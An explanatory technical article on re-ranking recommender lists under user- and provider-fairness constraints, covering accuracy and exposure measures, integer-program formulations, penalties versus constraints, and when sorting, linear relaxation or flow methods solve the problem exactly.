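# Re-ranking Top-k Recommendations under Fairness Constraints with Heuristic Search

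## What is fairness-constrained re-ranking, and what harm is it meant to reduce?

A recommender system predicts which items in a large catalogue a person is likely to want and shows them a short list of, for example, films, songs, groceries, online courses or job vacancies. Most systems base their predictions on what people have bought, played, rated or clicked. Fairness-constrained re-ranking takes the scored lists that the system has produced for all users and changes which items appear in them, or in what order, so that the lists satisfy a fairness rule while giving up as little predicted preference as possible. The rule may protect a group of users, or it may protect providers, such as the sellers, artists and employers whose items the system recommends.

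### From past behaviour to the final list

An online grocer's recommender system stores purchases in a table with a row for every user, a column for every item, and a mark wherever a user has bought an item. *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses Amazon grocery data with 151,254 recorded actions by 14,681 users on 8,713 items. That is about ten actions per user, which leaves 99.88% of the table blank.

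The base model, the trained recommender, estimates what belongs in the blanks. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. The model learns a row of numbers for each user and another for each item, multiplies the two rows entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is the preference score, an estimate of how much the user wants the item. In collaborative filtering, a very common approach, the numbers come from patterns across users, so users with similar histories get similar scores. An ordinary system then sorts the items by the user's scores and shows the top K, where K is often ten.

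A re-ranker runs just before the shopper sees any recommendations. The system first keeps the N highest-scored items as candidates, and the re-ranker picks the final list of K items from them. Here is an invented case with N = 5 and K = 3.

| Item | Preference score | Seller | Place without re-ranking | Place after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | large | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.88 | large | 2 | 2 |
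| C | 0.80 | large | 3 | – |
| D | 0.78 | small | – | 3 |
| E | 0.60 | small | – | – |

Suppose every list must contain at least one item from a small seller. Replacing C with D meets this rule with the smallest reduction in the list's total preference score, from 2.59 to 2.57. This reduction of 0.02 is called the score loss. Using E instead of D would give a score loss of 0.20.

If no small seller had reached the top five, the re-ranker could not have recommended one to this shopper. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* that the quality, variety and scores of the candidates limit what any re-ranker can achieve. A longer candidate list loosens this limit but takes more computing, as Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*.

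### Who loses from an ordinary recommender

The harm to users starts with uneven data. Heavy buyers each supply far more data than light buyers, so a model trained on everyone's purchases may fit the heavy buyers best. Li and colleagues compared the most active 5% of users with the remaining 95%. With NeuMF, a neural-network base model, grocery recommendations for the active group scored 36.02% on an accuracy measure called F1 (defined below), compared with 12.51% for everyone else.

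It is less clear how general this harm is. Ji and Zhang (2022), in *Do Loyal Users Enjoy Better Recommendations?*, tested five base models on four datasets, each covering ten years, and kept purchases from after the test year out of the training data. In most of their comparisons, the half of users with more recorded interactions got worse recommendations than the other half, which they attribute to the many outdated tastes in long histories. The exceptions came from two models that take account of the order of a user's purchases. Differences in method may explain some of the conflict with Li and colleagues, who isolated a small, very active group and ranked each user's held-back purchases against only 100 randomly drawn items. Ji and Zhang split users into halves and ranked the entire catalogue. Even where inactive users do worse on average, *Efficient and Responsible Adaptation of Large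 Language Models for Robust Top-k Recommendations* (2024) reports that some of them still get good lists, so low activity is at best a rough marker of poor recommendations.

The harm to providers also begins with skewed data. In MovieLens, a standard collection of film ratings, Mansoury and colleagues found that roughly 20% of the items hold about 65% of the ratings. A model trained on such data learns mainly what popular items are like. *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this skew grows. Some common training objectives further raise the scores of popular items. People also mostly respond to what the system shows them, so their clicks on popular items skew the next round of training data further. *CPFair* (Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo, 2022) reports that on the Epinion dataset, NeuMF gave 99.1% of all recommended places to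 the most popular fifth of items, the highest share among the paper's four base models.

Popular items may be popular because they are good, so an uneven share of places in recommendation lists does not prove unfairness. The case for unfairness is strongest when an item that few people see is as good as one that everybody sees. *Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a shop that promotes well-known sellers' products over equally good but less popular ones.

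The harm from bad recommendations depends heavily on what the system recommends. A poor list of films wastes part of an evening, but a job seeker who sees only badly paid vacancies may lose income for years. In recruitment, the recommended items can also be people, and *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018) points out that place in a ranking affects whether an applicant gets an interview, whether an Airbnb host finds guests and whether a writer finds readers. Small sellers cannot grow if buyers never see their goods, however good the goods are. Zhao and colleagues expect many of these sellers to leave the platform, which would leave the market to larger firms.

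There is also a legal argument for fairness. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) cites laws that forbid discrimination by gender, age or race in employment and housing. This argument does not automatically apply to the re-ranking experiments. Li and colleagues (2021) grouped users by activity and spending, and Naghiaei and colleagues grouped users by activity and items by popularity. These groupings are convenient because any interaction log contains the necessary data, but they give little evidence of how a system treats women or older applicants.

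### Fair to whom, and in what sense

Group fairness requires comparable outcomes for different groups, usually on average. Individual fairness, in its common form, requires similar treatment for similar individuals. Jin and colleagues give the example of two patients with similar illnesses, who should get recommendations of equivalent quality.

Meeting one of these requirements does not ensure the other. Two groups can have equal average accuracy while some members of each get excellent lists and others get useless ones. Li and colleagues therefore treat the two as independent in their 2022 survey. Wang and colleagues, however, say that individual fairness is in theory a special case of group fairness, with one person in each group. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since Wang and colleagues use "individual fairness" for any standard applied person by person, whether or not it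 refers to similarity.

Fairness also means different things for users and providers. Users want lists that suit them, so the usual measure for them is the user gap, the difference in average accuracy between two groups of users. Providers want attention, so the usual measure for them is exposure, the attention their items get from their places in users' lists. People disagree about what counts as a fair share of exposure, so someone has to choose which standard a re-ranker pursues. Li and colleagues in 2026 listed several in use, any of which a re-ranker can pursue: equal exposure for different groups, exposure in proportion to a sign of merit such as relevance or catalogue size, and the best attainable result for the worst-off provider.

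### Changing the data, the training or the output

An operator who wants fairer lists can start with the training data. Engineers can resample the records so that each group of users has a suitable weight, correct doubtful labels, or add artificial users whose behaviour offsets the skew in the data. They can then train any base model on the corrected data. In their 2022 survey, Li and colleagues list the drawbacks: the loss of accuracy is hard to predict, the lists may still be unfair, and the operator needs the technical means and the legal right to alter the records.

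Another approach changes how the model is trained. It usually adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to minimize, so that both unfair and wrong predictions increase it. This changes the scores themselves, which a re-ranker cannot do. However, the fix is specific to one model and one definition of fairness, and changing either can require retraining.

Re-ranking avoids that expense. It needs only scores and lists, so it works with any base model, including one whose inner workings the operator cannot inspect. Rahmani and Dehghan (2022), in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, stress that nobody has to retrain anything when the definition of fairness or the protected group changes. This is a strong reason to adjust the output if a platform expects its rules to change and already runs a costly model. However, the results depend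 on the candidate list. Re-ranking can also be combined with changes to the training data. Mansoury and colleagues found that correcting the ratings before training let a re-ranker reach comparable fairness from much shorter candidate lists.

### Measuring accuracy and exposure

Researchers test a list by holding out some of each user's recorded choices from training and checking whether the list contains them. Each held-out choice is a relevance label, and held-out accuracy is how well the final lists agree with these labels.

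F1@K combines two proportions. Precision@K is the share of the K listed items that carry a relevance label, and recall@K is the share of the user's labelled items that made it into the list. With P for precision and R for recall,

$$F1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the shopper in the table later bought B and D. The original list A, B, C has precision 1/3 and recall 1/2, so its F1@3 is 0.40. The re-ranked list A, B, D has precision 2/3 and recall 1, so its F1@3 is 0.80.

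The highest F1 score a user can reach depends on how many of their purchases were held back. With one held-back purchase and a list of ten, the maximum is 0.18, because the other nine recommendations must count as misses. Active users tend to have more held-back purchases, so part of an F1 gap between active and inactive users may come from this difference in maximum scores.

NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes order into account. A relevant item in place r adds $1/\log_2(r+1)$, which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.50 in third. The sum of these values, divided by the sum for the best possible ordering, gives a score between 0 and 1. For the shopper who bought B and D, the best list of three has those items in the top two places, for a sum of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. The original list has only B, in second place, so its NDCG@3 is 0.63/1.63 = 0.39. The re-ranked list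 has B in second place and D in third, so its NDCG@3 is (0.63 + 0.50)/1.63 = 0.69.

Rank-weighted exposure borrows the same weights. If $r_{u,i}$ is the place of item i in user u's list, the exposure of the item is

$$x_i = \sum_{u} \frac{1}{\log_2(r_{u,i}+1)},$$

where the sum runs over all users whose lists contain the item. The swap in the table moves 0.50 of exposure from C to D. Giving every place a weight of 1 turns the formula into a plain count of the lists in which the item appears, which many experiments use instead.

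Measuring a provider's exposure also requires deciding how to combine the exposure of its items. *TFROM* (2021), a re-ranking method for both users and providers, adds up the exposure of all a provider's items, while Li and colleagues (2026) average it over the provider's catalogue. If each item appears once, a seller with a hundred items has a hundred times the total exposure of a seller with one item, but the same average.

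The logarithmic weighting is a convention. It gives fifth place 39% of the weight of first place, but *TFROM* cites research in which users largely ignored the item in fifth place. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes a more general scheme that weights each place by the fraction of users who look at it. An operator with good viewing data could use that scheme, and might find that the lower places are worth less to a provider than the logarithmic weighting implies.

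### Score loss and held-out accuracy

Reports on fair re-ranking are easy to misread unless these quantities are kept separate. Re-ranking can never raise the total preference score of a list that already holds the K highest-scored candidates, since every replacement has an equal or lower score. Naghiaei and colleagues likewise note that when their method gives no weight to fairness, the best solution is the original list.

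Re-ranking can raise or lower held-out accuracy, because preference scores are only estimates. Replacing C with D lowered the preference score by 0.02 but raised NDCG@3 from 0.39 to 0.69. If the shopper had bought B and C instead, the same swap would have lowered NDCG@3 from 0.69 to 0.39. In tests on Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, Naghiaei and colleagues found that one base model's NDCG@10 rose from 0.0592 to 0.0662 when they re-ranked for fairness to users, and fell to 0.0570 when they re-ranked for fairness to providers. The drop can be much larger. In one set of tests in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), re-ranking the top 25 items with Borda count, a voting rule that merges rankings by awarding points for position, cut a nearest-neighbour model's NDCG@10 from 0.496 to 0.336, while a greedy substitution method left it at 0.496.

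A rise in held-out accuracy is meaningful only if the re-ranker did not see the relevance labels, which are unavailable in live use because the shopper has not yet chosen. Rahmani and Dehghan observe that several published methods, including the 2021 method of Li and colleagues, assume access to the labels during re-ranking. Missing labels are also ambiguous, because the shopper may have disliked the item or never come across it. Shoppers come across unpopular items less often, so held-out accuracy probably undervalues some of the items that fairness to providers brings into the lists.

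The survey by Jin and colleagues groups *TFROM*, *CPFair* and the 2021 method of Li and colleagues under heuristic search. It divides re-rankers into parametric ones, which train a further model to rearrange the lists, and non-parametric ones, which need no learning. It describes the non-parametric kind as integer programs, which are optimisation problems whose unknowns take whole-number values, here 1 if a user's final list includes an item and 0 if it does not. Heuristic search then looks for a good solution without a general guarantee of finding the best. The label fits some of these methods loosely. For example, Naghiaei and colleagues argue that adjusting the scores and sorting them solves their version of the problem exactly.

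## How is fair re-ranking written as an optimisation problem?

An integer program for fair re-ranking has one unknown for every pairing of a user with a candidate item. In 2021 Li and colleagues, who introduced the limit on the user gap, wrote a program of this form:

$$\max_{W}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}S_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}=K\ \text{ for every user } i,\qquad F(W)\le\varepsilon,\qquad W_{ij}\in\{0,1\}.$$

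Here n is the number of users and N is the number of candidates per user. $S_{ij}$ is the preference score that the base model gives to user i's j-th candidate. $W_{ij}$ is 1 if the user's final list includes that candidate and 0 otherwise, so the double sum adds up only the scores of recommended items. The first constraint requires every list to contain exactly K items. F measures how unfair the complete set of lists is, and the tolerance ε is the most unfairness the operator accepts. A minimum requirement fits the same form if F is the shortfall below the minimum and ε is zero.

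Without the fairness constraint, the best solution is to recommend each user's K highest-scored candidates. The constraint may make the best list for one user depend on everyone else's, which makes some versions of the problem computationally hard.

### Choosing items and ordering them

W determines which items a user sees, but not their order. Li and colleagues choose the K items first and then sort them by their original scores. This is enough if the fairness rule only counts places. In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) explicitly state the assumption behind such a rule, that every place in a list gets equal attention.

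When exposure depends on rank, the order of the items matters as well as how many come from each group. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* gives an example with six job applicants, three men with estimated relevance of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, and three women with 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. All six appear in the ranking, so each group has three places. But with the logarithmic weights, sorting by relevance gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39.

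A program that controls the order of recommendations needs a binary variable for every combination of user, item and position. For a list of ten drawn from 100 candidates, that means 1,000 variables per user instead of the 100 needed only to select the items. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* replaces the binary values with probabilities and then draws each ranking at random. Its fairness constraint holds on average over many draws, though a single ranking may violate it.

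### An example with three users

Suppose a shop has two popular items, A and B, and two items from small providers, C and D. All four are candidates for each of three users, and each final list has two places. The base model gives these preference scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| User 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| User 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

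Each user has six possible lists, so there are 216 possible outcomes. Without a fairness rule, everyone gets A and B, and the total score is 4.7.

### A minimum share across all lists

One way to protect providers is to reserve a share of all recommended places for a group of items. If $G_i$ is the set of user i's candidates that belong to the group, and q is the required share, the constraint is

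$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in G_i}W_{ij}\ \ge\ q\,nK.$$

The example has nK = 6 places, so q = 0.5 reserves three of them for small providers. The table gives the best lists for every possible requirement. The last row is for a different rule, which the next subsection explains.

| Small-provider places required | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B | A, B | A, B | 4.7 |
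| 1 | A, C | A, B | A, B | 4.6 |
| 2 | A, C | A, D | A, B | 4.5 |
| 3 | C, D | A, D | A, B | 4.2 |
| 4 | C, D | A, D | A, D | 3.8 |
| 5 | C, D | D, C | A, D | 3.2 |
| 6 | C, D | D, C | D, C | 2.5 |
| One in every list | A, C | A, D | A, D | 4.1 |

The first two places each lower the total score by 0.1, because users 1 and 2 each have a small-provider item that scores almost as well as B. (If only one place is required, giving D to user 2 would do equally well.) The third place lowers the total by 0.3 and the sixth by 0.7, so a strict requirement reduces the score much more per place than a mild one.

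With three places required, user 1 bears 0.4 of the total score loss of 0.5 and sees neither popular item, while user 3 loses nothing. The program picks user 1 because that user's scores are close together. This is reasonable only if a difference of 0.1 means the same for every user, which isn't guaranteed when the base model is trained only to rank each user's items correctly. Seputis and colleagues partly address this by dividing each user's total by that user's highest single score, but in this example the program still chooses the same lists.

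A group minimum can also leave some members of the group with nothing, since three places could all go to D. Several methods therefore set a minimum for each provider. *Guaranteeing Accuracy and Fairness under Fluctuating User Traffic* (2024) requires a minimum number of appearances for each provider in each time interval, and adjusts that number to the expected traffic. *FairRec* (2020) divides all places equally among the providers, multiplies each share by a number α between 0 and 1, and rounds down. If each of the four items has its own provider, an equal share is 1.5 places, so the strictest setting (α = 1) guarantees each provider one place. The lists in the row for two small-provider places already meet this minimum, with a score of 4.5.

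Other rules limit the difference between two groups. Zhao and colleagues describe one that compares average exposure per item. If long-tail items make up 80% of the catalogue, exact equality on this measure would give them 80% of all places. Equal totals for the two groups would give them only 50%, so an operator who sees the word "parity" should check whether it refers to groups or to items.

### A minimum in every list

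The last row of the table comes from a stricter rule, which requires at least m items from the group in each user's list:

$$\sum_{j\in G_i}W_{ij}\ \ge\ m\quad\text{for every user } i.$$

With m = 1, the total score is 4.1, compared with 4.2 when the rule only requires three places in total, although small providers get three places either way. The stricter rule can never give a higher total score, because any lists that satisfy it also satisfy the corresponding requirement on total places. The loss is also uneven across users. User 3, who has little interest in C or D, bears 0.4 of the 0.6 lost.

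Small providers may not prefer the stricter rule, which applies to every list. Their item always comes second under that rule, while the total requirement puts their item C first for user 1. With logarithmic weights, small providers get 39% of all exposure under the stricter rule and 46% under the total requirement.

A minimum in every list has practical advantages, since every user sees something from the protected group and the system can compute each list separately. Wang and colleagues distinguish such user-by-user methods from global ones, which re-rank many lists together.

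More detailed rules also control how high the protected items appear. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, set lower and upper limits on the number of items with a given property in the top k places, for every k. The limits can cover several overlapping properties, such as gender and ethnicity, and there may be no ranking that satisfies every limit.

*FairSearch* (2019) describes software that includes FA\*IR, a method that uses a statistical test to set the minimum number of protected items. A ranking fails the test if it has so few protected items that a random process with a target proportion p would be unlikely to produce it. With p = 0.5 and a 10% threshold, the binomial distribution requires one protected item by fourth place, two by seventh and three by ninth. These figures leave out the method's correction for testing every place. A target proportion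 of one half therefore guarantees only three protected items in a list of ten.

### A cap on the user gap

Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two groups of users, and let $M(W_i)$ be the held-out accuracy of user i's list. The cap that Li and colleagues use is

$$\left|\frac{1}{|Z_1|}\sum_{i\in Z_1}M(W_i)-\frac{1}{|Z_2|}\sum_{i\in Z_2}M(W_i)\right|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $|Z_1|$ and $|Z_2|$ are the numbers of users in the groups. They use F1@10 for M. F1 suits an integer program because, for a user with t labelled items and a list containing h of them, it simplifies to 2h/(K + t). Each hit adds a fixed amount, so the gap is a weighted sum of the unknowns. NDCG lacks this convenient property, because the value of a hit depends on its place.

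Suppose user 1 is very active and the other two are not. User 1 later chooses A and B, while users 2 and 3 choose A and D. If everyone is shown A and B, user 1 has an F1 of 1 and the others have 0.5, so the gap is 0.5.

If ε is zero, the gap must be closed completely. Showing A and D to users 2 and 3 would do this by giving everyone an F1 of 1, with a total score of 4.2. Replacing B with C for user 1 would also close the gap, by lowering that user's F1 to 0.5, with a total score of 4.6. The second solution is optimal because its total score is higher, even though it makes user 1 worse off and helps nobody. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small ε can greatly reduce accuracy for the advantaged group. An operator could forbid any fall in either group's average accuracy, which would force the first solution in this example.

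The cap on the user gap needs relevance labels, whereas the two exposure minimums need only a record of which items belong to which group or provider. Exposure rules based on merit fall in between, because they need an estimate of relevance. In live use there are no labels for the coming choices, so the operator needs a substitute:

- **Past choices.** Naghiaei and colleagues calculate the NDCG in their fairness term from the training data. Their definition also allows validation data, which are choices held back from training for tuning. Past choices are real evidence, but there are few of them for inactive users. If the shop never recommends an item twice, a user's past purchases will not be among the candidates at all.
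- **The base model's predictions.** Rahmani, Dehghan and colleagues estimate relevance this way when they re-test the 2021 method. Every candidate then has an estimate, but the estimates come from the same model whose poor service to some users prompted the re-ranking. If the model wrongly predicts that inactive users will like their lists, the program will see little or no gap to close.

### Constraint or penalty

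Instead of imposing a limit, an operator can put a price on unfairness. Naghiaei and colleagues maximise

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}W_{ij}S_{ij}-\lambda_1 D_{\text{users}}-\lambda_2 D_{\text{items}},$$

where $D_{\text{users}}$ is the accuracy of active users minus that of inactive users, and $D_{\text{items}}$ is the exposure of popular items minus that of long-tail items. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, each between 0 and 1, set the importance of the two gaps. The method deliberately does not enforce equality, because its designers feared a large loss of accuracy.

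In the three-user example, a simple penalty subtracts λ for every place that goes to a popular item. Replacing a popular item is then worthwhile whenever it lowers relevance by less than λ. A weight of 0.2 gives small providers two places, 0.35 gives them three, and 0.5 gives them four. A constraint can require that they get exactly one place, but no penalty weight makes this the only best answer, because the first two places each lower relevance by 0.1. Small providers get no places when λ is below 0.1 and two when it is just above.

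A constraint sets the required level of fairness, but not how much relevance is lost in meeting it. A penalty sets how much relevance to give up for a given gain in fairness, and the resulting level of fairness is known only once the problem is solved. A problem with a penalty always has a solution, whereas a constraint may be impossible to meet. Penalties also depend on the scale of the scores. If a retrained base model produced scores twice as large, a weight of 0.2 would no longer give small providers any places in the example, while a requirement of two places would be unaffected.

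A penalty can also overshoot equal exposure. Naghiaei and colleagues keep the sign of each gap, so once long-tail items have more exposure than popular ones, subtracting the gap raises the objective. A large enough weight will therefore push the lists well past equality. In the example, any weight above 0.7 gives all six places to small providers. Using the absolute value of the gap would prevent this but make the problem more complicated.

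The two approaches can be combined. *Multistakeholder recommendation with provider constraints* (2018) starts with strict provider constraints and moves them into the objective as penalties. Its algorithm then adjusts the penalty weights step by step, so the operator doesn't have to guess them.

### Maximising fairness with a floor on quality

The problem can also be written the other way round, with fairness as the objective and a limit on the loss of quality. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* describes both versions. In the example, an operator who requires a total score of at least 4.4 can give small providers at most two places. Lowering the minimum to 4.2 allows a third. The resulting lists are the same as before.

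*Equity of Attention* (2018) minimises unfairness subject to a limit on ranking quality, because people find a limit on quality easier to interpret than one on unfairness. The method aims to give each ranked person or item attention in proportion to relevance, added up over a series of rankings. It minimises the total deviation from those proportions while keeping each ranking's quality to at least a fraction θ of the original. It measures quality with NDCG, using the system's own scores in place of relevance labels. At θ = 1 only items with tied scores can change places, and at θ = 0 any order is allowed.

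Because this floor applies to every ranking, it also prevents the whole loss in score from falling on one user. Suppose each user in the example must keep at least 90% of their original total score. Users 1 and 2 would keep 94% and 93% with one small-provider item each, so both can take one. User 3 would keep only 73% and so must see A and B, which leaves small providers with two places in total.

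A fairness constraint is the natural choice if a law or contract promises providers a certain share. A quality floor suits an operator who has decided how much predicted preference to give up and wants as much fairness as possible in return.

### What the candidate list rules out

$W_{ij}$ exists only for candidates, so the program cannot recommend anything else. The largest number of places that a protected group can get is

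$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(K,|G_i|),$$

where $|G_i|$ is the number of group items among user i's candidates. Shortening the candidate lists in the example shows the effect on the best total score:

| Small-provider places required | N = 4 | N = 3 | N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | impossible |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | impossible |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.1 | impossible |
| 4 | 3.8 | impossible | impossible |

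With N = 3, each user has only one small-provider candidate, so user 1's list can no longer include two. Small providers can still get three places, but the third must now be in user 3's list, with a greater loss of relevance. With N = 2, everyone's candidates are A and B, so no fairness rule or weight can bring in C or D. Requiring a minimum in every list is especially likely to fail, because a single user with too few suitable candidates makes the whole program impossible to solve.

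Some experiments hide this limit because their candidates always include the relevant items. Li and colleagues included every held-out choice among the test candidates. *Reproducing FACTER* (2026), which re-tests a fairness method for recommenders based on language models, also places the relevant items in a fixed pool to study ranking separately from search, and notes that this set-up assumes successful retrieval. In a live shop, the item a user wants may rank 400th and never become a candidate. Results from these experiments therefore show how well a method chooses among suitable items, and probably overstate what it would achieve after an ordinary cut-off.

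An operator can choose candidates with fairness in mind. *Equity of Attention* re-ranks 100 candidates at a time. It always includes the k most relevant, where k is the number of top places the quality floor covers. It fills the rest with those that have received the least attention relative to their relevance. Choosing all 100 by relevance might leave little room for fairness, but without the k most relevant, the quality floor might be impossible to meet.

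The other remedy is to drop the cut-off and treat every item as a candidate for every user. Seputis and colleagues do this, which gives about 1.6 million unknowns for a small MovieLens dataset with 943 users, and 100 million for their Amazon data.

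## When does the problem need heuristic search, and when is sorting enough?

An optimisation problem can be easy even with millions of yes-or-no unknowns. Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some method always finds the best answer in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for every problem in a large class that includes many scheduling, packing and routing problems. Nobody knows such a method, and most experts doubt one exists. Heuristic search makes sense for NP-hard problems, and for easy problems that are too big to solve in the time available. Fair re-ranking can be easy or NP-hard, depending mainly on how the fairness rule makes one choice depend on another.

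### Sorting with a bonus

With no fairness rule, sorting each user's candidates by preference score is enough. Sorting is also enough when the operator puts a fixed price on unfairness instead of a limit. Let $g_{ij}$ be 1 if user i's j-th candidate belongs to a favoured group, such as items from small providers, and 0 otherwise. If each place for the favoured group is worth b, the objective is

$$\sum_i\sum_j W_{ij}S_{ij}+b\sum_i\sum_j W_{ij}\,g_{ij}=\sum_i\Big[\sum_j W_{ij}\,(S_{ij}+b\,g_{ij})\Big].$$

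Each bracket contains only one user's choices, so the best list for that user is the K candidates with the highest adjusted scores, $S_{ij}+b\,g_{ij}$. Penalizing the items outside the group by b instead gives the same lists, because each list has K places and one group can gain a place only if the other loses one.

In the three-user example, a bonus of 0.35 for C and D gives these adjusted scores:

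| | A | B | C | D | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.95 | C, D |
| User 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.85 | A, D |
| User 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.65 | A, B |

Any bonus between 0.3 and 0.4 gives small providers three places. Below 0.3, A outranks D for user 1, and above 0.4, D outranks B for user 3.

Naghiaei and colleagues use this method. When exposure is a plain count, their algorithm adds $\lambda_2$ to the score of each long-tail item and subtracts it from the score of each popular item, which has the same effect as giving each long-tail item a bonus of $2\lambda_2$. It makes a similar adjustment for the user's group and then sorts. The running time is proportional to the number of users times the number of candidates. Sorting is enough because the penalty uses the signed gaps. If it used their absolute values, the benefit of adding a long-tail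 item to one user's list would depend on how many long-tail items the other users' lists already contained, and the algorithm could no longer solve the problem separately for each user.

When exposure is weighted by rank, sorting by adjusted score is still optimal if each position has the same weight for preference as for exposure. Sorting puts the highest adjusted scores in the most heavily weighted positions. If the two weights differ, each list becomes an assignment problem, in which items are matched to positions. The Hungarian algorithm solves this exactly in polynomial time.

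### From a bonus to a required share

A bonus can also solve a problem with a strict limit. Write S(W) for the total preference score of a set of lists W, and G(W) for the number of places it gives the favoured group. Suppose that sorting with bonus b produces lists W\* with exactly q favoured places. Since W\* maximises the adjusted total, any other set of lists satisfies

$$S(W)+b\,G(W)\le S(W^*)+b\,q.$$

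If W also has at least q favoured places, then $S(W)\le S(W^*)-b\,(G(W)-q)\le S(W^*)$. So W\* has the highest score of any list that meets the requirement, and an operator can look for the right bonus by trial and error.

Some requirements can't be met by choosing a bonus alone, such as exactly one small-provider place in the example. At a bonus of 0.1, C ties with B for user 1 and D ties with B for user 2. Making only one of these swaps gives the best lists that meet this requirement.

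Sorting the swaps by how much they lower the total score avoids the search for a bonus. The swap with the smallest loss adds the highest-scored favoured item not yet in a user's list and removes the lowest-scored item from outside the group. Each further swap for the same user loses at least as much as the last, because the incoming items get worse and the outgoing ones get better. In the example, the losses are 0.1 and 0.3 for user 1, 0.1 and 0.6 for user 2, and 0.4 and 0.7 for user 3. Making the q swaps with the smallest losses gives the optimum for any q, so reserving a share of all places for one group never requires heuristic search.

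### A few limits shared by all users

Counting places gives every favoured item equal weight. Suppose instead that each appearance of C earns its provider an expected 3 cents, each appearance of D earns an expected 2 cents, and the shop has promised small providers at least 4 cents in total. Replacing B with C for user 1 lowers the total score by 0.1 and earns 3 cents. Replacing B with D for user 2 also lowers the score by 0.1 and earns 2 cents, although only one more cent is needed.

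A standard approach is to let each $W_{ij}$ take any value from 0 to 1, which relaxes the integer program into a linear program solvable in polynomial time. Here the relaxed optimum gives C to user 1 and half of D to user 2, for a total score of 4.55. The operator can't show a user half an item, so it must round. Rounding D up gives a score of 4.5 and earns 5 cents, while rounding it down gives 4.6 but earns only 3 cents, which breaks the promise.

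With few shared limits, little rounding is necessary. Suppose there are m linear limits that add up choices across users. A linear program with a solution of this kind always has an optimum at a corner of its feasible region, where the constraints that hold exactly determine every unknown. Let f be the number of fractional entries at this corner, and let u be the number of users whose lists contain them. Determining f unknowns takes at least f equations. The only ones available are the list-length equations of those u users and at most m shared limits, so

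$$f\le u+m.$$

The entries in each user's list add up to the whole number K, so a user with any fractional entries has at least two. Hence $f\ge 2u$, or $u\le f/2$. Substituting this into the inequality gives $f\le 2m$, so at most $m$ users have fractional entries in their lists.

For a shop with 10,000 users, 100 candidates per user and two shared limits, this means at most four of the million unknowns are fractional. If scores lie between 0 and 1, rounding them changes the total score by less than four points. When K is ten, that total covers 100,000 recommendations. Rounding may slightly breach a limit, but the operator can allow for this by setting the limit a little tighter beforehand.

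Similar results appear outside recommendation. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) considers whom to include in a programme under two overall limits. There are no lists to fill, so at most two people have fractional entries, and the per-person loss from rounding approaches zero as the population grows. *CASH* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) chooses a subsidy level for each account on an advertising platform, keeping the overall subsidy rate between a minimum and a maximum. Only one of these limits can bind at a time, so at most one account has a fractional choice. The system rounds that choice, then tries to repair any breach by changing single accounts.

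With fixed labels and accuracy measured by F1, the cap on the user gap is also equivalent to two linear constraints, one for each direction of the gap. If the tolerance is above zero, at most one can bind at a time. The relaxed problem therefore has an optimal solution with at most two fractional entries, both in the same user's list.

The guarantee weakens as the number of limits grows. If 5,000 providers each have a minimum income, the relaxed solution may contain 10,000 fractional entries. Rounding could then leave a small provider with nothing, even if the total score hardly changes.

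### A quota for every item

Quotas that count appearances avoid this difficulty, however many there are, because the problem becomes a minimum-cost flow problem. Each user sends K units through pipes to candidate items, with at most one unit going to each item. Another pipe leads from each item to a common exit, and a quota sets the minimum or maximum flow through that pipe. The cost of sending a unit from a user to an item is the negative of the user's preference score for that item.

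Such a network always has an optimal solution in whole numbers. Suppose each item in the example has a quota of one, and a trial solution gives users 1 and 2 each A, half of C and half of D. Swapping some of user 2's C for the same amount of user 1's D keeps every list length and item total the same, and raises the score by 0.3 per unit swapped. After half a unit, user 1 has all of C, user 2 has all of D, and the total score has risen from 4.35 to 4.5.

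The argument works in general because the totals at each junction are whole numbers, so if one pipe carries a fraction, another pipe at the same junction must too. Following these pipes eventually leads around a loop, through the common exit if necessary. Moving flow around the loop in at least one direction does not lower the score, and this can continue until one of these pipes carries a whole number. Repeating the process removes all the fractions.

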